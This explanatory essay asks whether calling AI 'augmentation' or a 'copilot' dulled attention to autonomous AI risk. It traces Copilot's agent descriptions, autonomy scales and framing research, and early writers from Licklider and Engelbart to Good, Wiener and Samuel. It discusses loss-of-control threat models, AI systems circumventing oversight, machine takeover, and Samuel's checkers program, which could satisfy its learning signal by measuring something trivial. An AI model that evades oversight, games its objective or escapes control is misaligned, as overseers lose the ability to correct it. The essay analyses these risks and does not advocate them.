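# Has describing AI as augmentation shaped attention to the risks of autonomous AI?

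## Augmentation, autonomy and how a description could shape attention

In writing about computers, augmentation means using a machine to raise what a person can do while the person directs the work. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart described versions of this idea in the early 1960s. It grew into a research programme, intelligence augmentation (IA), which people often contrast with artificial intelligence. Companies later adopted the language, selling products as assistants and copilots. People also describe AI as machines that act on their own, and many of the harms that AI safety researchers study come from machines acting without direction. It therefore matters whether calling a system an aid has hidden those harms, made them easier to see, or made no difference. No known study measures this effect directly, so the evidence has to come from old texts,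 company statements, laws, incidents and experiments on language, which differ a good deal in what they can prove.

### One product under two descriptions

GitHub Copilot, a coding product from Microsoft-owned GitHub, is described both as augmentation and as autonomous AI. Microsoft's training module *GitHub Copilot, your AI pair programmer* presents it as a companion to someone writing code and moves quickly to productivity, with the claim that AI now writes 46% of new code. A reader who starts there will probably ask how much time Copilot saves, how often its suggestions are wrong, and whether programmers who rely on it forget how to program.

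GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* starts instead by saying that the agent can "work independently in the background to complete tasks, just like a human developer". The agent reads and edits code and runs tests in its own temporary computing environment. A person can give it a task, or set it to run on a schedule or whenever someone opens a new issue (a written bug report or request). Each session ends after 59 minutes, and nobody can extend that limit. The page also warns administrators that the agent can see and change files they have told Copilot to ignore. A reader of this description would naturally ask what the software can access, what started it and who can stop it. Microsoft's *Accelerate development with GitHub Copilot Cloud Agent*, a module about the same agent, lists its protections, main risks and mitigations among the things to learn.

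The words don't account for all of this, because the cloud agent does things that code completion cannot, and different software raises different questions. A better comparison would keep the software the same and vary the name, which Copilot's makers have nearly done by accident. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025), which uses an earlier name for the cloud agent, calls it an "asynchronous, autonomous developer agent". Visual Studio Code's *Explore Agentic Development* calls it an "autonomous AI developer", and Microsoft's *Understanding and enabling the GitHub Copilot Cloud Agent* calls it an "autonomous development assistant". In the pair-programmer module, Microsoft calls it an "autonomous AI assistant" that carries out tasks "under your direction". However, there is no record of whether customers worried about different things depending on which name they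 saw.

### Automation, autonomy and the risk in question

*Automation* means a machine doing a task in place of a person, whether or not it chooses its own steps. An automatic lift, for example, does the lift operator's job but chooses almost nothing. *Autonomy* is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings, such as files, websites or other programs.

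Usage in the field is looser than this. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and uses a working definition, an AI system with tools that let it take actions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. In their example, a program that can use only a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

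*Autonomous AI risk* is harm from actions an AI system takes that its developers and users did not intend or cannot stop. A mild example is a coding agent deleting a file that nobody asked it to touch. The extreme case is loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". According to the same document, people could cause this deliberately by releasing highly agentic systems.

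Writers on augmentation worry about many other risks of AI, and those worries are easily mistaken for concern about autonomous AI. An author can warn at length about misuse, job loss and deskilling without considering a machine that acts against its instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions. Using a chatbot for fraud is malicious use, because the system does what its user wants. Job loss can occur even when the system works perfectly, and so can deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they leave the work to a machine. The report cites a clinical study in which doctors' unaided detection of tumours was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis.

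Concerns about deskilling and loss of control overlap in one place. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes up a distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because they trust the system or fear falling behind competitors. Deskilling can contribute to passive loss of control, because people who have forgotten how to do the work will struggle to take it back. A fair rule is to count a warning about dependence as a warning about control when the author says that people are handing over decisions, and as a warning about deskilling otherwise.

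### Two scales

People usually think of human and machine roles as lying on a single scale, where a larger role for the machine means a smaller one for the human. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published such a scale, with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

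Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objected in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that this forces a trade-off that good design can often avoid. He drew human control and computer automation as separate axes. Playing the piano involves high control and low automation, while an airbag is the reverse because it has to fire before anyone could decide anything. A digital camera is high on both, since it handles focus and light by itself while the photographer decides what the picture will be. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes this scheme as the fullest modern statement of Engelbart's kind of augmentation. Shneiderman saw danger both in too much automation with too little human control and in too much human control with too little automation to catch human mistakes, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) keeps both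 warnings.

Shneiderman writes "automation/autonomy" as though the two were one quantity, but the camera example supports his argument much better for automation than for autonomy, because a camera automates a great deal and chooses very little. Whether human involvement and machine autonomy can both be high depends on what autonomy means. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, which makes the two opposites. But if autonomy means only that nobody approves each action, a person can still set the goal, watch the work and step in.

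Some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appear to give it more autonomy while still supervising it. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share passes 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic reads this as a move from approving steps to monitoring them. Interrupting 9% of turns is hardly close supervision, and software that runs longer gives users more to interrupt, but the figures do rule out the idea that people simply stop supervising once they grant autonomy. Human involvement is therefore a poor guide to how much the machine decides.

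People seldom separate the scales in conversation. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) found in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that people placed AI on a single scale from tool to coworker.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They describe one model with one set of tools at five levels of autonomy, in which the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They write that the "copilot" metaphor suits the operator level, the lowest, where the user does the planning and the software acts only when someone invokes it or approves its suggestion. By that measure, the name no longer fits the Copilot cloud agent, which can plan, edit and test before a person reviews the result.

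### How a description could change what people notice

A *frame* is a way of describing something that makes some features and questions prominent and leaves others out. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) set out the standard account in communication research, in which frames define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Entman's main example is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% chose the same certain option when it was described in terms of deaths. Entman also cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a single term can carry a frame.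 Once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses another risks sounding uninformed. "Copilot" may have become such a term.

A description could shape attention to autonomous AI risk by leaving a system out of a category of danger. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the five user roles and requires stricter governance as autonomy rises. If staff classified a product as "operator" because of its brand name, the stricter controls would not apply to it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, contains a subtler example. On one of the scales it covers, the risk attached to Level 1 systems is over-reliance, which is a real problem but concerns the user. Categories can also help, because a firm rule that an assistant never acts without confirmation makes it obvious when one does.

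Describing AI as augmentation could also shape attention by placing responsibility on the user. If software works "under your direction", a bad result looks like the fault of whoever directed it or skipped a review, and the developer could get too little of the blame. Shneiderman would draw a different lesson from the same language. He rejects calling computers teammates or collaborators, and wants human responsibility stated clearly because this pushes designers to give people real control. We can distinguish the two effects by looking at what the developer built after assigning the responsibility, since a stop button and a readable log are better evidence of real control than the slogan.

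How a system is described could also affect what gets tested. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has assessors place a system on a scale that runs from applications "purely for assistance purposes" to those with the human out of the loop. Assessors then specify how far people must be able to intervene. A team that thinks of its product as an assistant has good reason to measure the quality of its suggestions, but little reason to check for autonomous replication or resistance to shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both among the things to examine when assessing loss-of-control risk.

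Describing AI as augmentation could also influence regulation and funding. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* points out that the levels of driving automation show how a scale of this kind can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice. Bengio and colleagues note that institutions can set incentives that favour augmenting labour over automating it. The level of risk may then change separately from the attention it receives. For example, a funder who pays only for AI that assists people might reduce the number of autonomous systems, and so the risk, without anyone having studied that risk. Proposals for "tool AI", which would compute and report answers but take no action itself, similarly aim to reduce risk by limiting autonomy.

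The language of autonomy isn't neutral either, because the promise of autonomy can also make people less attentive. Shneiderman complains that Tesla's name "Autopilot" suggests the cars are more capable than they are, and can encourage drivers to stop watching the road.

### What would count as evidence

Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers. Advertisements that call software an assistant therefore show that companies favored the word, but not that it affected how much attention readers paid to the risks of autonomous AI. Four other kinds of evidence are stronger.

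The most direct evidence that a description shaped attention is the reasons people gave at the time. If an engineer or official wrote that a system needed no safeguard *because* it only advised, the description played a part in at least their stated argument. Such a statement is stronger evidence in an internal memo than in a press release. It is also informative when someone starts or stops worrying after a system is described differently but has not itself changed. Usually the system has changed too, which makes it harder to tell whether the description mattered.

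The wording of a law, unlike most descriptions, has force whatever anyone believes. If a statute exempts software that merely assists, classifying a product that way changes what a company must do. This is strong evidence about duties but weaker evidence about attention. Controlled experiments are best at isolating cause because they vary only the wording, but results from volunteers who read a paragraph about a chatbot may not apply to engineers who have spent years building one. A text's failure to mention autonomous AI is the weakest evidence, since the subject may simply fall outside its topic, as it would in an essay about text editing.

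A strong rival explanation for the silence is that early systems were too weak to be dangerous, however people described them. Even in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. If that was right, a programmer in 2021 was right not to be alarmed by code completion. This explanation also predicts that attention will rise with capability, and by August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* was reporting new research on control-undermining behaviour and on agents with high levels of cyber autonomy.

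The two accounts have different implications in some cases. If framing matters, equally capable systems should get different scrutiny when they are described differently. Weak hardware can explain silence about the risks of the machines of the time, but not why an author who forecast machines cleverer than people didn't ask who would control them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has been possible for a long time. It ties control to setting and achieving goals, which is much broader than the Singapore definition, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. It is also partly substantive, because the damage a system can do depends on its access and permissions as well as its intelligence. Boeing's MCAS, the flight-control software behind the 737 MAX crashes, did harm without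 being intelligent. According to Shneiderman, its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and nobody trained the pilots to override it. The weakness of early AI is therefore a good explanation for early silence about permanent loss of control, but it does not explain well why people were silent about machines that do harm before anyone can stop them.

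## 1960–1965: the founders of augmentation and machines that outthink people

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) argued for a close partnership between people and computers and accepted that machines might one day outthink people. Weak hardware alone therefore cannot easily explain what he left out about the future.

### Licklider's partnership and what comes after it

Licklider's argument starts from a record of his own work. In 1957, after finding no suitable time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, he tried to log what he, as "one moderately technical person", did during working hours. He soon noticed that the main thing he did was keep records. A complete log would have had to include the time spent keeping it, so he settled for a less detailed one.

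About 85% of Licklider's "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he chose what to attempt largely by how much clerical work it involved. He had logged only his own time and admitted that this was weak evidence about scientists in general, but it explains what he wanted a computer for.

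In the partnership Licklider proposed, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask questions and judge the results. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot the graphs. They would also make elementary evaluations of possible courses of action. They would do some diagnosis and pattern-matching too, but with "a clearly secondary status" in that work. People would also handle very improbable situations when they came up. Licklider pointed out that the combined probability of such situations is often much too large to neglect.

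When a program of the time met a case its programmer hadn't foreseen, it stopped and waited for someone to extend it. Licklider wanted computers to help in situations that nobody could plan for, and he relied on a person to fill the gaps, which is the closest he comes to a safety measure. That works only if the person understands what the machine is doing and has time to step in. Licklider did worry about time, but his concern was that people are too slow. He thought it would be dangerous for a military commander to count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision, and his answer was to couple people more tightly to the computer.

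Licklider also expected the two partners' contributions to blend, and he treated this as a normal feature of close cooperation. If a man and a computer both recalled relevant precedents, and the computer then suggested what the man already favoured, it would be hard to say who had contributed what. He insisted that this wasn't far-fetched, since the American air-defence system SAGE already suggested courses of action. This blending makes it hard to check whether the person is directing the work.

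In his summary, Licklider stated without qualification that people would set the goals, but in the body of the paper he wrote that they would do so "of course, at least in the early years". He observed that we give other people goals but give computers step-by-step instructions. He wanted to give computers goals too, and he expected that they would eventually work out their own procedures for reaching them, which would make them more autonomous. He illustrated goal-seeking with a joke borrowed from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who published a warning about goal-seeking machines that same year.

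Licklider thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. He mentioned a program by Herbert Gelernter that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar mistakes. To avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but said people and computers would work in partnership until then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", and he expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in the intellectual history of mankind.

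Licklider did not warn of any danger in what would follow. He didn't ask who would set the goals after the early years, or why machines that no longer needed human partners would go on serving them. His silence is odder given his metaphor of symbiosis, which he based on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. Their partnership lasts because the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food, but Licklider expected machines to stop needing people.

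Thinking of computers as partners did not stop him from seeing that they might become superior, since he said so in the paper. But he did not go on to consider that people might be unable to control machines that think better than they do. The idea of partnership may have hidden that problem from him, but the paper's purpose is at least as good an explanation. He made the concession to avoid an argument, and then spent much of the paper on memory, programming languages and displays, where readers would not expect a discussion of machine takeover. The problem's distance in time is a weaker explanation, because he was willing to look ten years ahead.

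### Engelbart's architect and his clerk

Douglas Engelbart gave augmentation its fullest early theory in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) prepared for the Air Force. He defined the aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He thought that anyone who functions in a modern society already gets a great deal of help with this from artefacts, language, methods of working, and the training that makes the other three usable. He called the person and these aids together the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained.

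He insisted on the whole unit because a change to one part can alter the rest. Suppose a writer has a typewriter that copies any passage of an old draft when he runs a stylus over it. The writer can put down his thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, so he may attempt more complicated arguments. The new artefact has changed his method, which makes further changes worthwhile.

Engelbart's best-known illustration is an architect who works at a screen about three feet on a side, controlled by a computer that Engelbart calls the architect's "clerk". The architect calls up a steep hillside site in perspective, points to two places, and reads off the distance and the difference in height. He enters a reference line and an excavation appears. Then he specifies a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch concrete walls, adjusts the result, and asks the clerk for catalogue information. When he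 checks whether glare from the windows could blind a driver on the road above, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Later it combines the future occupants' daily routines to find where the building will be congested.

The clerk automates a great deal of work but has almost no autonomy. It finds the glare only because the architect thought to check for it, and Engelbart leaves the decision about the window to the architect. The clerk can only put pictures and numbers on a screen. If a calculation is wrong, the building may be bad, but the clerk cannot order concrete. A reader with this example in mind would sensibly worry about errors and about architects who stop checking, but would have no particular reason to worry about what the clerk might do on its own.

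Engelbart did allow for machines that work without people. He sorted the processes in his system into those that take place wholly within a human, those that artefacts execute "without human intervention", and composites of the two. Writing a memo is a composite, in which a person plans the text and a machine may print it. When he introduced these categories, he didn't ask what happens if an artefact's process does something the human didn't intend. He treated such processes as components of the system, and described the human as its policy maker, goal setter and supervisor, as well as its clerk, janitor and proprietor. He gave the human control when he set up the framework, but didn't argue that the human could keep it.

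Engelbart was also suspicious of talk about intelligent machines. He wrote that a layman who watches a computer do something complicated may credit it with a mysterious power of thought. If we trace the source of that intelligence, we find program statements made of simpler operations, then machine commands, circuits, and eventually transistors and resistors, none of which is intelligent. He concluded that intelligence comes from organisation, and thought the same was true of nerve cells in a brain. This explanation makes computers less mysterious, but it doesn't show that we can control them, since a well-organised system of unintelligent parts can still do things that nobody wanted.

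The same reasoning led Engelbart to the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which he credited to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics. People had jokingly suggested it during the study, and Engelbart's group at first rejected it because they hoped to match existing human intelligence better to its problems, not to make people cleverer. They later accepted it on the understanding that a person's native intelligence stays the same, and that the amplified intelligence belongs to the person together with the tools, language, methods and training. Engelbart took the name from Ashby but used it only for systems that include a human.

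Engelbart also had a theory about whether words like "clerk" matter. He cited the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf and the writer Alfred Korzybski for the view that people who lack words for a kind of concept are less likely to learn much about it. He added his own hypothesis that the tools people use to handle symbols also shape their language and thought. As a test, he tied a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower, less precise and more tiring, and anyone who wanted to hurry had to write larger. He reasoned that a civilisation with only brick-sized pencils would have kept fewer records, done fewer calculations and developed different ideas.

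The experiment shows that tying a pencil to a brick makes writing harder. The rest of the theory is speculation, though quite plausible. If it is right, people who learn from Engelbart's report to think in terms of a human and his clerk would find it harder to think about a machine with aims of its own. Engelbart didn't draw this conclusion, and his experiment couldn't have tested it.

### Good's docile machine

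The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, was thinking about much more independent machines at almost the same time. His famous paper grew out of talks in October 1962, the month of Engelbart's report, and January 1963, according to the author's note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964.

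Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which he defined as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called this process an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, most likely with vast artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess what principles its successors would use.

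The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no reason to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought that if a machine could reach that level, it could probably reach ultraintelligence for about double the cost, which would make it worth building.

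Good's passage about control is half a sentence long. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is close to circular, because people must already have enough control over the machine to get an honest answer about how to control it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat takes the condition as a sign that Good didn't expect people to work out the method for themselves.

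Barrat also complains that writers who quote the passage usually leave the condition out. The collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* omits it by ending the sentence with a full stop after "need ever make". Shortening the quotation was enough to remove the question of control, even though nobody had called the machine an assistant.

Good (1959) had been more direct a few years earlier, writing in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that machines designing better machines could bring either a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Turing had gone further in 1951 and expected machines to take control at some stage, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Both men had therefore raised the worry before Licklider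 published, although he cited neither. Good's remedy also shows that a writer can describe machines as serving people and still worry about their autonomy, since he thought they would have to be given that aim.

Good wrote much less about people and machines working together. According to one line in the same collection, the machine's strengths are speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and man's is imagination. Licklider built his whole proposal on nearly the same comparison. For Good, this difference could only be temporary, since a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity surpasses them in imagination too. He mostly described people as reacting to what such machines do. He expected the machines to create social problems and perhaps also to solve them, and he thought people would fear and respect them and might even love them.

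The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later objected, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits. His criticism is fair, because Good's paper begins with survival and gives control a single clause. Describing a machine as independent and far cleverer than people evidently doesn't guarantee much attention to the danger.

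In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, Good wrote of himself in the third person that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening line should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He had changed his mind about whether people would be in a position to insist on docility, though not his description of the machine.

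Licklider and Good both expected machines to surpass people, but only Good asked about control. This difference fits the theory that thinking in terms of partnership turns attention away from autonomous machines, but it fits equally well with the explanation that Good's argument led naturally to the question of control and Licklider's didn't. Good described how machines would take over the design of their successors and people would lose their part in the process. Anyone who follows that argument will soon wonder what purposes the successors would serve. Licklider conceded only that machines would be better at thinking, which wouldn't obviously put them in charge. Comparing two authors who wrote on different subjects can't show which explanation is right.

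### Were there two camps?

The comparison would be more informative if the 1960s had contained two separate communities, each with its own vocabulary. The journalist John Markoff has popularised a history in which John McCarthy led a camp that wanted to build artificial intelligence and Engelbart led another that wanted to extend human intelligence. The goals did differ. McCarthy and his co-authors proposed a research project in 1955 on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Engelbart's example of the architect does not depend on that conjecture, because the architect supplies the intelligence. Licklider's wish to avoid an argument also suggests that people disagreed.

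But Licklider fits neither camp. He counted himself among the supporters of artificial intelligence by writing "(other) enthusiasts", and he placed symbiosis between AI and the older idea of machines as mere extensions of the human arm and eye. Engelbart said that the development of "artificial intelligence" had in a real sense been going on for centuries, meaning the growth of language, tools and methods. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, reported that AI researchers themselves disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" even about what exactly they expected to do.

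The two kinds of work also had a common funder. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) set up an information processing office under Licklider. According to National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, the office under Licklider and his immediate successors paid for problem solving, theorem proving and "intelligent automata", as well as tablets, graphic systems and other research on communication between people and machines. Project MAC at MIT supported both. Its subject was time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once, and which Licklider had listed in 1960 as a prerequisite for symbiosis. Roughly a third of its annual budget of $2.3 million, or about $770,000, went to AI.

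The Air Force had funded both augmentation and AI before ARPA's office existed. It paid for Engelbart's report and for much of the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose Logic Theorist proved theorems in mathematical logic. SRI, where Engelbart had written his report, also came to do both kinds of research. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded an AI laboratory there, and in 1966 SRI opened its own AI centre, which was soon building a robot called Shakey.

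Agencies often support rivals, so a shared funder doesn't prove shared beliefs. Markoff's contrast still describes reasonably well what McCarthy and Engelbart were each trying to build, but it is a poor guide to who worried about which risks. AI and the study of human-computer interaction separated more firmly later, so this period has no isolated group of augmentation researchers whose attention to risk we could compare with everyone else's.

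There is also no sign that Licklider's commitment to partnership made him hold back money for AI. National Academies Press reports that in 1964 he called AI central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command and control systems. His concern for the commander with ten minutes to decide had become a reason to fund AI. Project MAC's AI money came with few specific objectives, and for the first ten to fifteen years of ARPA support, researchers such as McCarthy and Newell could treat their work as essentially free of immediate applications. Helping people was part of the justification for the spending, but it did little to restrict what the researchers could build.

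## 1960–1964: Wiener's warning, Samuel's reply and IBM's obedient computer

In the same year as Licklider's paper, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in the journal *Science* that a comforting belief about computers was stopping people from seeing how dangerous they could be. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attributed the belief to "the man in the street", who assumes that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People often take this to mean that a machine's makers will always control it and can change its course whenever they like. According to Wiener, this was why many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" and dismissed Samuel Butler's early prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener was therefore claiming that a description of computers had reduced attention to the risk of machines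 acting on their own. He gave no survey or examples to support this, but four months later an IBM researcher defended the same belief in the same journal.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener began with machines that play games. The simplest kind scores each possible move using fixed weights for things like pieces gained and mobility, and its opponents find its style rigid. A learning machine also periodically reviews past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and plays on with those, so tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours, checkers machines of this kind became clearly better than the people who had programmed them. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

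Wiener's board-game example didn't by itself show that a machine's escape from control would be dangerous, so he added a point about time. He accepted that people might always be able to work out eventually why a machine did what it did, but this could be long after the machine had finished. He compared the problem to a driver hitting a wall before he can brake, and to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work but he can't stand because he can't sense his body's position. Even with an off switch, an operator may not know to use it in time, and this can happen without the machine being more intelligent than he is.

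Wiener then considered the goals people give machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also cited W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. He advised that if we can't interfere with a machine once it starts, we should make certain that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

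His most serious example was nuclear war. A machine would have to learn from war games, because gathering enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. Wiener thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines this way in the future, but he described only simpler automata as "probably already in use".

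The article is especially relevant to augmentation because Wiener found the danger in cooperation between people and machines. He expected disastrous results "wherever two agencies essentially foreign to each other are coupled" in pursuit of a common purpose that hasn't been fully communicated between them. Licklider saw tighter coupling as a remedy for slow human decisions, but Wiener thought the difference in speed between people and machines was one of the main sources of danger.

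Wiener made a similar point about assistants. He wrote that we want a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help us, and also subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. The risk he saw came from how capable the helper was. Like Good, he could think of machines as helpers and still worry about their autonomy. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that parts of Wiener's article overlap strongly with later discussions of AI risk there.

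### Samuel's reply and his checkers program

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", doesn't work by magic and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into a machine comes out, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

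Samuel was right that his machine had no will, but Wiener's argument didn't require one. Wiener had brought up genies and monkeys' paws because the magic in such stories grants a wish exactly as it was worded. A machine with no intentions except its programmer's can still bankrupt a bottle factory by following its instructions exactly. Samuel also conceded a great deal with the phrase "subsidiary intentions", which would cover a strategy that the programmer had never thought of.

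Respected researchers also supported one of the alternatives that Samuel treated as absurd. Burck reported in *Fortune* in 1964 that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon considered man no more or less determinate than a computer, since his genes program him at birth and experience programs him afterwards.

Samuel's own program is the best test of his reply. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program, in eight or ten hours of machine time. The program usually looked at least three moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and assumed that its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for it. In the more adaptable of its two learning methods, the score was a weighted sum:

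score = piece advantage + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Each t measured some feature of the position, and each w was the weight the program gave to that feature. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. It chose the weights itself, and whether each feature counted for or against a position. After each move, it compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, it had probably undervalued the earlier position, so it tended to give more weight to the features that had counted in that position's favour.

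Samuel couldn't have predicted which features the program would weight most heavily. In one series of 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. He noted that this version "has never learned to play in a conventional manner". Its openings were weak, its middle game was good, and after 28 games it still couldn't win a standard ending with two kings against one. He had also tried and failed to define some of the concepts that expert players seem to use.

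Samuel did fix the goal. The program always scored having more pieces than its opponent as good, and learning couldn't change this. He pointed out that if he reversed the sign of the scoring term for pieces, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would make it better at losing them. This supports Samuel's claim that the purpose came from the programmer, but it also supports Wiener, because a program with the wrong purpose would have learned just as efficiently.

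A footnote in the paper is even closer to Wiener's worry. The program learned by making its early scores agree more closely with its later ones, and Samuel realised that it could do this by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Its scores would then agree perfectly but would not show who was winning. He prevented this by forcing the program to include piece advantage. He was able to close this gap between what he asked for and what he wanted because he understood the program well enough to see it.

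The paper also describes a programming error that disabled part of the learning procedure during some of the tests. Somebody put that error into the machine, so it fits the rule that nothing comes out that nobody put in, but nobody wanted it there. The rule is true if it means that a program's behaviour follows from its instructions and data, but false if it means that the programmer foresaw or intended the behaviour. People need something like the second meaning to feel safe.

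Samuel nevertheless had good reasons not to fear his own program. It took about 30 seconds to choose a move, showed it on the console lights, and then waited for a person to enter a reply with switches or punched cards. If learning went wrong, he could return it to an earlier state by hand. It also wasn't a very strong player. Samuel's later progress report, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, acknowledged that it still couldn't beat checkers masters, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* judges that it never lived up to the claims made for it. The program shows that a machine can surprise the person who made it, but Wiener's claim that such surprises could be disastrous depended on imagined machines that were faster and had more power over the world.

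Samuel kept his view as he looked further ahead. Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told Burck that programs would one day modify their own rules, program other machines, and design and build more powerful ones. I. J. Good was then describing much the same process, but he made the machine's docility a condition. Samuel thought people would necessarily stay in control, because a machine couldn't do any of these things until a person had shown it how. In his view, that person would have to understand more than the machine.

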